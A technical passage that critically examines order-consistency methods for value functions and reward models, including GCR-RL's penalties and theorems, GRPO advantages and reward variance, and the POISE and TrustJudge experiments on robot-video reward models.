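The soft version of GCR-RL uses a squared penalty while a value network trains. For each batch's preference graph, it computes a set of adjusted values V̂ that stay close to the network's values V but mostly follow the graph. The total loss is

L_TD + λ_ord (L_fidelity + μ L_violation + λ_rank L_rank) + other terms

- **L_TD** is the ordinary temporal-difference loss.
- **L_fidelity** is the average squared difference between V̂ and V.
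- **L_violation** is the average, over all arrows, of the squared amount by which V̂ violates each constraint, including any margin.
- **L_rank** is the average of log(1 + e^(V̂(v) − V̂(u))) over arrows from u to v.

The ranking term has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. It keeps pushing two values apart even after they are in the right order, so it counteracts the ties that projection creates. But it also widens gaps that need no correction. If two values are correctly ordered at 3 and 1, minimizing the squared change plus this term, with a weight of 1, widens their gap from 2 to 2.11.

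One of the other terms encourages equal values for equivalent situations, such as mirror images of the same position. Another measures how much of the evidence the graph keeps. Zhang and colleagues describe this term as non-differentiable, so it gives the network no gradient to learn from, and they leave it out of the full objective in their appendix.

The weight μ controls how closely V̂ follows the order, and λ_ord controls how closely the network follows V̂. Suppose the temporal-difference targets are 1 and 3, the order is reversed as before, and μ is so large that V̂ satisfies the constraint exactly. Without the ranking term, the network's values still violate the constraint by 2 / (1 + λ_ord), which is 1 when λ_ord = 1 and 0.2 when λ_ord = 9.

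The penalty's strength also depends on the batch. The fidelity term averages over states and the violation term averages over arrows, so m is equivalent to μ times the number of states divided by the number of arrows. In a batch of 32 states, μ = 10 corresponds to m = 20 with 16 arrows but only m = 5 with 64. For a pair whose states have no other arrows, the share of the violation that remains is 2.4% in the first case and 9.1% in the second.

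In each training step, the algorithm adjusts V̂ with one to five gradient steps and then updates the network. Zhang and colleagues start with a small λ_ord and raise both it and μ as the updates become less noisy. Enforcing the order weakly at first limits the damage from wrong arrows. Enforcing it more strictly later helps only if the arrows have become more accurate. Less noise doesn't prove that they have, because updates can also become less noisy when training reinforces the learner's own mistakes.

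### GCR-RL as a hard constraint

The hard version changes the values directly. Each update both reduces existing violations and follows the temporal-difference gradient, after removing any part of the gradient that would change the gap between values ordered by a constraint.

With values of 1 and 3, the violation is 2. The method gives each constraint a slack variable, which records how far a satisfied constraint is from its limit and starts at zero here. A full correction step divides the violation equally among the two values and the slack, which moves the values to 1.67 and 2.33. The slack can't go below zero, so it stays there. Repeating the step reduces the violation from 2 to 0.67, then 0.22, then 0.07. Even full steps therefore approach the constraint gradually, and smaller steps are slower.

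The method removes any change to the gap between the two values, including changes the constraint allows. Suppose the correction has brought both values to 2, and a new update would raise the first by 0.4 and leave the second alone. The result would satisfy the constraint, but the method instead raises both values by 0.2, which keeps them tied. Ordinary projection would let the first value rise by the full 0.4.

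If the method applied this rule to every arrow, it would also freeze the gaps between values that are already in the right order. Values of 5 and 1 would have to move together, and so would the values of all states connected by arrows. Zhang and colleagues suggest enforcing only arrows that are violated or nearly violated. This lets wide gaps change, but the tied pairs still move together until a later batch produces a graph without their arrow.

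### Testing the theorems

Zhang and colleagues prove that the adjusted values contain no cyclic preferences. Any list of numbers has this property, even a random one, so this result is no evidence of the method's quality. They also prove that the values agree with the true order on every correct arrow. With no margin, giving every state the same value would also meet this condition.

A more ambitious theorem concerns the Bellman error, the average squared difference between the network's action values and their targets. It states that after one update

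new error ≤ old error − C₁ × violation + C₂ × squared change

The violation in the bound is the amount that remains in V̂ after the correction. It is zero at the exact projection, so the bound does not guarantee a decrease there and even allows an increase.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the error falls when μ is large enough. In their proof C₁ grows in proportion to μ, but the two-value example shows that this growth doesn't compensate for the shrinking violation. In that example, the guaranteed reduction is proportional to m times the squared violation.

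| m | Violation | m × violation² | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.09 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.98 |

The reduction is largest at m = 0.5 and then shrinks towards zero, while the squared change approaches 2. C₂ never falls below a fixed positive number, so a large weight makes the bound worse. Projection may still reduce the Bellman error in practice, but this theorem doesn't show that it will. The proof also assumes most of what the theorem is meant to prove, namely that repairing a violated arrow lowers the Bellman error in proportion to the violation, apart from a correction term.

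According to another theorem, a larger order weight lowers an upper bound on how much the values fluctuate during training. The proof assumes that errors shrink with each update even without the penalty. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the earlier example with values θ and 2θ, which diverge even though their order never changes.

The result also requires a small step size. In the two-value example, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 and a squared penalty with weight m = 1 multiplies the error in the gap by 0.4 at each step, so the gap converges. With m = 10 the factor is −3.2, so the error changes sign and grows at each step. Raising the weight without reducing the step size can therefore cause the oscillation that the penalty was meant to prevent.

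Zhang and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the learned arrows agree with the true order if each update has the correct sign more than half the time. That assumption fails when the learner consistently overestimates a state, as in the earlier example where a wrong estimate reversed X and Y. The sign also shows only whether a state's value should rise, not whether it should exceed another state's. If a state has an estimated value of 1 and a target of 1.5, its value should rise, but it may still belong below a state with a value of 5.

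### The claimed speed-up from order

Zhang and colleagues claim that if a learner already knows the true order, constraints reduce the data it needs by a factor equal to the batch size divided by the order's width. The width is the size of the largest group of states in which no two are ranked relative to each other. A full ranking has a width of 1, so with a batch of 32 fully ranked states, the learner would need 1/32 as much data.

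Known results for isotonic projection suggest a smaller gain than Zhang and colleagues do. In the best case, where all 32 true values are equal, projection reduces the expected total squared error from 32 to 4.06 times the noise variance, a factor of about 8. They argue that the constraints reduce the degrees of freedom towards the width of the order, which is one for a full ranking, but 32 ranked states can still have 32 different values for the learner to estimate.

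The claim fits the known rates better for orders based on several criteria. A square grid of n options ranked on two criteria has a width of √n, so the claimed gain is also √n, which matches the n^(−1/2) error rate from Han and colleagues. For a 10 × 10 × 10 grid, the claimed factor is about 13, and the known rate gives about 10 if we ignore constants. The comparison is approximate because the isotonic results measure error in the values under independent noise, while the claim is about the Bellman error.

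### Bias and variance

The expected squared error of any estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Zhang and colleagues argue that order constraints lower the variance and add bias only to the extent that the imposed order is wrong. Their proof of the claim about variance uses the fact that projection never moves two sets of values further apart, so it can't increase their total variance.

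A small example shows both effects. Suppose two options are both worth 2, and their raw values are equally likely to be 1 and 3 or 3 and 1. The constraint requires the first value to be at least as large as the second, which holds for the true values. Projection changes 1 and 3 to 2 and 2, and leaves 3 and 1 unchanged.

| | Variance | Squared bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 2 | 0 | 2 |
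| Projected values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The total error halves, but the projected values average 2.5 and 1.5 instead of 2 and 2. Projection adds bias here even though the order is correct, because it corrects only the errors that break the order. Unlike the bias from a wrong constraint, this bias would shrink with more data, since the raw values would vary less.

### Choosing the weight

The best weight depends on how often the comparisons are right. Take the raw values of 1 and 3 again, and suppose that the true values are 2 and 2 if the comparison is right and 1 and 3 if it is wrong. If the comparison is right with probability p, moving each value by t gives an expected squared error of

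2p(1 − t)² + 2(1 − p)t²

The expected error is smallest when t = p. For a comparison that is right 80% of the time, each value should move by 0.8, which corresponds to m = 2 or k = 1.6. The expected error is then 0.32, compared with 0.4 for exact projection and 1.6 for no change.

The corresponding weight for a squared penalty is p / (2(1 − p)). It rises from 0.75 at 60% reliability to 4.5 at 90% and 49.5 at 99%. This supports starting with a weak penalty and strengthening it over time, provided the designer ties the schedule to the measured accuracy of the arrows and not just to the number of training steps.

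In practice the true values are unknown, so a developer has to compare several weights on data kept out of training. One test is how often the trained model agrees with held-out comparisons. The developer should hold out whole prompts or situations instead of single pairs, because the training constraints may already imply the order of a held-out pair. The test should also count ties separately from reversals.

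Held-out comparisons usually come from the same judge as the training comparisons, so they share its biases. Even a few scores from people the developer trusts provide a more independent test.

Suppose experts score the five options in the earlier path at 1, 3.2, 2.9, 2.1 and 5. The next table compares each solution on the path with these scores.

| k | Squared change | Remaining violation | Squared error against experts |
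|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 3.33 | 4.67 | 0 | 0.66 |

The error is lowest at k = 2, where one violation remains. The experts also put the fourth option below the second and third, so the assumed order is wrong there, and enforcing it fully makes the scores worse.

Plotting the squared change against the remaining violation shows the tradeoff between them at each weight k. Removing the first unit of violation takes a squared change of 0.5, the second takes 1.5 and the third takes 2.67. At any point on the curve, k is the squared change needed to remove one more unit of violation. If the final stretch is steep, the last few constraints conflict strongly with the raw scores, so people should check those comparisons first.

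The plot alone isn't enough to choose the weight, because neither axis measures accuracy. If a strict weight does better on held-out comparisons but a weak one matches the experts' scores better, the comparisons probably share a bias, and a stricter penalty would only make the model reproduce that bias more closely.

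## Checking whether the right order is enough for the policy

An order says little about the gaps between values, and whether those gaps matter depends on how a system uses the values.

Best-of-N sampling needs only the order of the scores. A language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score, so any change that keeps the scores in the same order selects the same answer. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. The order of the losing answers makes no difference, but a tie for the highest score does. In the rice example, the projection gave both A and B a score of 1.5, so best-of-four would have to choose between them at random, although the annotators preferred A.

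### When the gaps change the choice

Suppose three outcomes have true values of 0, 9 and 10, and a model estimates them at 0, 1 and 10, which is the right order. An agent can choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the other two.

| | Middle outcome for certain | Even chance of the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 9 | 5 |
| Estimates | 1 | 5 |

An agent that relies on the estimates takes the gamble and loses 4 on average. Isotonic projection would leave the estimates unchanged, because they contain no reversal. More comparisons between pairs of outcomes wouldn't reveal the error, but a comparison that includes a gamble would. If someone finds the middle outcome exactly as good as a 90% chance of the best and a 10% chance of the worst, its value on this scale must be 9.

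The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when chance affects the next state, because an action's value is then an average over several possible next states. Even without chance, the gaps between state values matter, because bootstrapping adds the immediate reward to the next state's value. Suppose action L earns 2 now and leads to a state worth 9, while action R earns nothing and leads to a state worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, L is worth 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1 and R is worth 9. If the learner estimates the two states at 1 and 10, their order is still right, but L appears to be worth only 2.9, so the learner picks R. It also uses 9 instead of 10.1 as the current state's target, which spreads the error to earlier states.

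To act well, a learner needs the right order of actions within each state. GCR-RL ranks states, and in this example the correct ranking of the next states leads to the wrong action.

### Which changes to a reward keep the best policy

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward function preserve the optimal policies, those with the highest expected total reward. One such change is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor. Along any path, these additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state), so the total reward changes by the same amount for every path from the same start.

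Preserving the order of the individual rewards is not enough to preserve the best policy. Suppose one path gives rewards of 6 and then 6, and another gives 10 and then 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 11.4 and 10. Squaring every reward keeps the rewards in order, but the totals become 68.4 and 100, so the second path becomes the best.

Skalse and colleagues also give the exact condition for a fixed environment. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

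average of [R₂ + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(current state)

for every state and action, with equality for exactly the actions that were optimal before. Ψ acts as the new value function. The rewards for all other actions can be anything low enough to keep those actions worse. In a single choice between rewards of 10, 9 and 0, changing them to 10, 0 and 9 preserves the best choice but puts the other two in the wrong order.

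Comparisons between whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions an agent goes through, are enough if the agent controls which trajectory occurs, because it can follow the top-ranked one. In an environment with chance, each policy is a gamble over trajectories, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that noiseless comparisons between trajectories do not contain enough information to find the best policy. Preferences between the gambles are enough, because they determine the reward up to a form of potential shaping, positive scaling, and changes to the rewards for steps that can never occur.

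Noisy comparisons can reveal the size of the gap between two options as well as their order. If a labeller's mistakes follow the logistic formula, a 79% preference for B over C implies a gap of 1.3. A labeller who never made mistakes would prefer B every time, whether the gap was 0.1 or 10. The developer can infer the gap only if the noise follows that formula and there are enough labels to measure the percentages. Replacing the percentages with the majority winner, as Xiao and colleagues propose, discards the information about the gap's size.

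Some policies also depend on the scale of the rewards. A Boltzmann policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is the action's value minus the state's value. With β = 1 and two actions whose values differ by 1, the policy picks the better one 73% of the time. Doubling every reward raises this to 88%. Language-model training that penalises changes from the original model also depends on the scale, since doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight.

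Any guarantee that assumes a fixed environment can fail when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the true reward is 4 in both. A learned reward of 104 for one state and −96 for the other has the same average, so it leads to the same policy. If the probability of the second state rises to 60% after deployment, the learned average drops to −16, while the true reward is still 4.

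### The argument that order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs only to preserve the true order of answers, a goal they call order consistency. They prove that, under certain conditions, a Bradley–Terry network's score differences approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. But they consider this more than a developer needs, since any increasing transformation of the true reward would select the same answers.

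The proposed alternative scores each answer separately. A classifier learns to predict whether an answer won or lost its comparison, and the predicted log odds of winning are the answer's score. Developers can then use ordinary classifiers, such as decision trees, instead of a network that reads answers in pairs.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets, using an existing reward model to provide the true scores. They used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally did better, especially with noisy labels, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. They chose best-of-N partly because training a separate language model for every run would have taken too much compute, so the experiments don't test whether order is enough for policy-gradient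 training.

The argument that the right order is enough holds for best-of-N and for contextual bandits, in which an agent makes a single choice in each situation, as long as the scores rank the options by their average reward. It does not extend to planning under uncertainty or to bootstrapping. For policy-gradient training, it holds only in the limit. Without a penalty for changing the original model, the policy with the highest expected score always gives the top-ranked answer, regardless of the gaps between scores. But developers usually stop training after a few passes through the data, and the gaps affect what the policy has learned by then.

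### How policy-gradient training uses the gaps

Policy-gradient training makes answers with above-average scores more likely and answers with below-average scores less likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common version for language models, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

(score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The table applies this formula to three answers with the values from the gamble example.

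| Answer | True value | Advantage | Estimate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.82 |
| Middle | 9 | 0.59 | 1 | −0.59 |
| Best | 10 | 0.82 | 10 | 1.41 |

The middle answer's advantage is positive under the true values but negative under the estimates, even though both rank the answers in the same order. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number would not change the advantages, but changing the size of one gap relative to another does.

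Replacing the scores with ranks of 0, 1 and 2 would give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both cases. Liu and colleagues' rewards, which count wins minus losses, have the same effect because any full ranking of four answers gets rewards of 3, 1, −1 and −3. Using ranks makes the update depend only on order, but it treats all gaps between adjacent answers as equal.

If projection pools a whole group, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The prompt then provides no learning signal.

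Groups that are almost tied have the opposite problem. Scores of 3.00, 3.00, 3.00 and 3.01 give advantages of −0.58 for the first three answers and 1.73 for the last, the same as scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5. A difference of 0.01, which may be noise, therefore affects the policy as much as a difference of 4. Programs usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this reduces the effect only when the spread is about as small as the constant.

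Dividing by the spread also makes small margins matter much more than their size suggests. In the earlier example where projection pooled four reversed scores at 3, a margin of 0.01 would give projected scores of 2.985, 2.995, 3.005 and 3.015, and advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A margin of 0.5 would give the same advantages. If the comparisons are wrong and the raw scores were right, a group that would have given no learning signal instead trains the policy in the wrong direction, and a tiny margin does this as strongly as a large one.

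### Accurate rankings that train slowly

Razin and colleagues study reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across the answers a policy is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn answers. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still have low variance if it gives nearly the same score to all the likely answers.

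They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. If all the gaps shrink to a tenth, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and this minimum time rises by a factor of about 4.6. When the variance is low, the gradient is small, and it can't grow quickly because the higher derivatives are small too.

According to a related theorem, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy, while a very inaccurate one does so quickly. For example, suppose a reward model gives one excellent answer a high score and ranks the other 99 answers in reverse. It orders only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%, but the large gap between the excellent answer's score and the others moves the policy towards that answer. A further theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the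 starting policy, because different policies write different answers. These two theorems assume a separate adjustable parameter for every answer, and all three theorems assume exact gradients.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and a public dataset. They also built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards of different answers without changing their order. The table shows three of the six and the true reward, on a common scale.

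| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True order with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from the learned models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed.

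After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. The experiment used only six reward models, one of them built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general, and Razin and colleagues note that it doesn't always appear. High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

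Isotonic projection without a margin always lowers the variance of the scores it changes. In a group of equally likely answers, the variance falls by the sum of the squared score changes divided by the number of answers. For the rice scores, it falls by 0.18 / 4 = 0.045, from 0.672 to 0.627. A large repair can therefore improve the ranking but slow training.

### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some wrong rewards speed up training. In their simplified model, each answer has an adjustable number called a logit that sets its probability, and training changes the logit at a rate of

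probability × (reward − current average reward)

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and a bad answer has a reward of −1 and the remaining 69%. The average reward is −0.44. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.014 and the mediocre answer's at 0.372, about 26 times as fast. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre answer. If the mediocre answer's reward is lowered to −1, only the best answer's logit rises. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer starts out rare enough.

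The helpful error here is giving the mediocre answer and the bad one the same value. An ordering constraint would allow this tie unless it included a margin. The benefit depends on the answers being unrelated, because learning a mediocre answer that resembles the best one can also make the best one more likely.

They found a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit sometimes led it to learn only the easier one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed.

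### Does ranking accuracy predict the trained policy?

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' ranking accuracy with the improvement in true reward. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They also tried a measure that ignores a ranking mistake if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average, because training makes such answers less likely despite the mistake. This measure usually predicted the improvement better than ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement also stayed below 0.4.

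Accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than it predicts the results of policy training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that scores on their benchmark, which Liu and colleagues used to measure cycle rates, correlate strongly with best-of-N results. For policy training, they found the benchmark helpful but not sufficient. Results could get much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models, so a developer can't simply choose the reward model with the highest score.

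Definitions of accuracy also differ in how they treat ties. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half correct, while Shang and colleagues count it as wrong. A reward model that gives every answer the same score would get 50% under the first definition and 0% under the second.

### Reward models that learn the strength of preference

Annotators' graded judgments contain information about the gaps between scores. Afsharrad and colleagues learn thresholds that divide score differences into levels, instead of setting margins by hand, such as 3, 2, 1 and 0 for judgments from "significantly better" to "negligibly better".

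Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better" and "significantly better" are 0.5 and 2, with −0.5 and −2 for the opposite preference. In the rice example, B scores 1.3 higher than C, so the model gives a 33% chance that an annotator calls B significantly better, 36% slightly better, 17% about equal and 14% worse. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the annotators' judgments as likely as possible. On new data, the predicted level was within one step of the annotator's about 85% of the time.

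Learned score gaps still need a fixed scale. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the scores and thresholds fit every training judgment, the optimisation has no finite solution unless something limits their size. Plain Bradley–Terry training has a similar problem when annotators always prefer A to B. The loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the final gap partly depends on when training stopped.

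*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. These probabilities can represent disagreement, for example when an answer has equal chances of the lowest and highest ratings. Labels of good, normal or bad tie parts of the scale to absolute quality. Adding them changed overall benchmark accuracy by less than one percentage point, but such benchmarks mostly measure order, so they would not show whether the gaps between scores improved. The training also pushes preferred answers towards the top of the scale and rejected answers towards the bottom, which can exaggerate small differences.

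### Checks before training

A developer can look for ties by having the starting policy write several answers to each prompt and counting the groups in which all the scores are equal. The scores also show the spread within each group. To judge whether a small spread is meaningful, the developer can train the reward model twice with different random seeds and see how much the score differences between answers change. If they change by as much as the spread, normalising the advantages would mostly amplify noise. The developer could then skip those prompts or stop dividing by the spread.

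Calibration tests whether the gaps are the right size. For a Bradley–Terry model, the developer can sort new human comparisons by the predicted gap and count how often the higher-scoring answer wins. At a gap of 1.3, it should win 79% of the time. If it wins only 60%, the true gap is about 0.4 and the model's gap is roughly three times too wide. If every gap is off by the same factor, only the scale changes and choices between gambles stay the same, but those choices can change if small gaps are accurate and large ones are three times too wide.

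Malik and colleagues include a simpler test of gaps, using questions with several correct answers. For the prompt "Name a colour of the rainbow", a reward model might score "red" 5, "green" 3 and "brown" 2. Both correct answers score higher than the wrong one, but "red" leads "green" by 2, while "green" leads "brown" by only 1. Training would then push harder for one correct answer over the other than for "green" over the wrong answer.

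To check a value function, the developer can run the policy many times from each state in a sample and compare the average returns with the estimates. The developer can then replace the estimates with their ranks and repeat the system's decisions to see which ones depend on the size of the gaps between estimates.

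## Testing whether consistency improved behaviour

The checks in the last section examine scores before training. To find out whether an ordering constraint improves behaviour, a developer has to train one system with the constraint and one without it, then compare what they do.

### A fair comparison

The systems with and without the constraint should start from the same model, learn from the same data and go through the same training stages, so that only the constraint differs. The test should measure an outcome that the constraint doesn't guarantee, such as ratings from people, the reward in a game or a robot's success rate.

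To help show why a constraint worked, the developer trains a second system, a placebo, with the same number of edits or arrows chosen at random. If the placebo does just as well, the gain came from something other than the order, such as training on fewer labels.

Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds, because two runs with identical settings rarely give the same result. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Averaging five runs of each version reduces this to 0.6 points.

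### How accuracy and consistency part ways

Suppose a model compares ten pairs of answers and also scores every answer. Its comparisons are right on eight pairs, and its scores put seven pairs in the right order. If all the mistakes fall on different pairs, the comparisons and scores disagree on five pairs, so the model is 50% consistent. If the scores are also wrong on both pairs that the comparisons get wrong, the two disagree on only one pair, and the model is 90% consistent even though neither its comparisons nor its scores are more accurate.

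More generally, let a be the share of pairs on which the comparisons are right, and b the share on which the scores are right. If there are no ties and a + b is at least 1, consistency lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. A model can therefore become more consistent by making the same mistakes in both formats.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, measured three kinds of consistency in ten language models that acted as judges:

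- **Transitivity** is the share of randomly chosen groups of items, here groups of five, whose comparisons contain no cycle.
- **Commutativity** is the share of pairs that get the same verdict when the two items swap places in the prompt.
- **Negation invariance** is the share of pairs on which the verdict reverses, as it should, when the prompt asks the opposite question.

Each model was run with two prompts, one for an immediate verdict and one for written reasoning before the verdict. When the models compared summaries for coherence, reasoning lowered transitivity in all ten, by an average of 27 points. Average agreement with human annotators changed by less than 0.1 points. For Llama-2-13B, agreement rose from 58.3% to 66.6% while transitivity fell from 86.6% to 55.8%. A developer who chose the prompt with fewer preference cycles would have picked the less accurate one for this model.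 The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that the reasoning applies slightly different standards to each comparison. They also found that transitive models tended to repeat their verdicts when asked again, so transitivity seems to measure stability more than correctness. Commutativity was a better guide to accuracy. When they reworded the prompt in ten ways, the wordings whose verdicts changed least when the options were swapped generally produced the verdicts that best matched human judgments.

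### Edited scores for robot videos

Wang and colleagues tested POISE by training a reward model with 4 billion parameters on 181,692 labels from GPT-5-mini, a larger model. They compared its output with human labels on 7,030 test items. Their accuracy figure averages how close the model's scores are to human ratings and the share of its comparisons that match the human verdict. Their consistency figure measures how often the model's scores agree with its comparisons.

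| First training stage | Reinforcement stage | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raw labels | None | 77.09 | 64.81 |
| Conflicting scores dropped | None | 76.59 | 67.08 |
| Conflicting scores dropped | Edited scores | 77.96 | 71.90 |
| Conflicting comparisons dropped | Corrected comparisons | 75.48 | 64.94 |
| Both dropped | Both corrected | 77.53 | 69.79 |

The edited scores appear only in the reinforcement stage because the first stage trains the model to imitate both a score and GPT-5-mini's explanation of it, and the explanation may no longer fit once POISE has changed the score. The second row therefore shows the effect of removing 5,945 scores rather than editing them. Removing them made the model more consistent but slightly less accurate. A control run that drops 5,945 scores at random could show whether these changes came from removing the conflicts or just from losing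 data.

The model trained with the full recipe, in the third row, scores 0.87 points higher in accuracy and 7.09 higher in consistency than the model trained on raw labels. But the raw-label model had no reinforcement stage. That stage took about 20 hours on eight GPUs, on top of 30 hours for the first stage, so the extra training could explain part or all of the gain. Running the same reinforcement stage on the same 5,945 items with their original scores would test this.

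The fourth row shows that a reinforcement stage doesn't always help. Cleaning only the comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.61 points, although it changed fewer than 3% of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the raw comparisons were more diverse and that this outweighed the harm from their cycles. The drop could also be due to chance, since the table gives one result per recipe and no spread across seeds.

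### Where the accuracy gain came from

The reported comparison accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct comparisons out of 672 pairs of videos and 696 pairs of answers. These percentages imply that the model trained on raw labels got 1,108 of 1,368 comparisons right, and the full recipe got 1,114. A difference of six could easily be chance. For example, if the full recipe corrected seven of the raw-label model's errors and introduced one new error, eight flips of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 about 7% of the time.

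The larger change was in the scores for robot videos, where the average error on the five-point scale fell from 1.07 to 0.96. The error for answers to questions about the videos rose slightly, from 1.07 to 1.08.

The same pattern appeared when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model of 8 billion parameters. The error on videos fell from 1.05 to 0.98, the error on answers rose slightly, and the number of correct comparisons fell from 1,103 to 1,100. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.25 points, while consistency rose by 9.92. Most of the rise in consistency must therefore have come from scores and comparisons agreeing more often, not from better comparisons. Seeing the improvement on videos in two models makes it more credible, although both models had the extra reinforcement stage.

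Results for other models in the same tests also show that the two measures are only weakly linked. The full recipe made the smaller model more consistent than GPT-5-mini (71.90 against 68.09) but not more accurate. RoboReward, an earlier reward model built on the same base and trained only to score videos, was 5.8 points more accurate than the untrained base model but 4.9 points less consistent.

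### Averaging the model's uncertainty

*TrustJudge* addresses conflicts differently, by averaging all the ratings, weighted by their probability, instead of taking the most likely one. A model that gives a 60% chance to a rating of 4 and a 40% chance to a rating of 3 produces a score of 3.6. Wang and colleagues applied the method to the outputs of three trained or untrained models with 4 billion parameters, without further training.

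| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full POISE recipe | 77.96 | 78.57 | 71.90 | 68.81 |
| RoboReward | 67.83 | 70.29 | 57.26 | 65.55 |
| Untrained base model | 62.06 | 64.56 | 62.20 | 60.46 |

This comparison is less confounded than the one for POISE because it uses the same model before and after. Accuracy rose in all three cases, but consistency rose only for RoboReward.

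Accuracy can rise while consistency falls if the method corrects a comparison but leaves the scores wrong. Suppose the model scores a failed attempt above a successful one and also prefers the failed attempt when it compares the two. Correcting only the comparison makes the model more accurate, but the comparison then conflicts with the scores. For the POISE model, averaging corrected a net 16 comparisons and barely changed the accuracy of the scores, which fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that reinforcement learning made the model more confident, which left less uncertainty to average.

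Applying the averaging method to the training labels worked much worse. It gave 77.02 for accuracy and 62.02 for consistency, both lower than with the raw labels.

### Does the reward model train a better policy?

To test whether their more accurate reward model improved the system that learned from it, Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a video generator to start from a single image and show a robot carrying out an instruction. One copy learned from their reward model and the other from RoboReward, with otherwise identical settings. Three annotators compared the copies' videos on 68 tasks, and the majority preferred the copy trained with the new reward model on about 69% of them.

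That is about 47 wins out of 68, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 79%. If the tasks are independent, two equally good generators would produce a result this uneven only about 0.2% of the time. The interval doesn't cover differences between training runs, because the settings list a single seed.

The test also compares two reward models that differ in much more than score editing. Unlike RoboReward, the new one learned from comparisons and from questions about the videos. On the benchmark, the full recipe beat RoboReward's accuracy by 10.13 points, and the model trained on raw labels beat it by 9.26, so about 91% of the lead was present without any score editing. Training another generator with the raw-label model would show whether editing helps.

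The published examples have the same limitation. In one, a robot told to put an onion in a pot moved an egg instead and left the onion on the table. The POISE model gave the attempt a 1, the lowest score, which matched the human label. RoboReward and the untrained models gave it a 4 or 5. The example shows no result from the model trained on raw labels, which might also have given the attempt a low score.

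Wang and colleagues acknowledge that generating videos differs from controlling a robot. A generated video can show a convincing grasp that would fail with a real gripper.

### Removing cycles from a judge's verdicts

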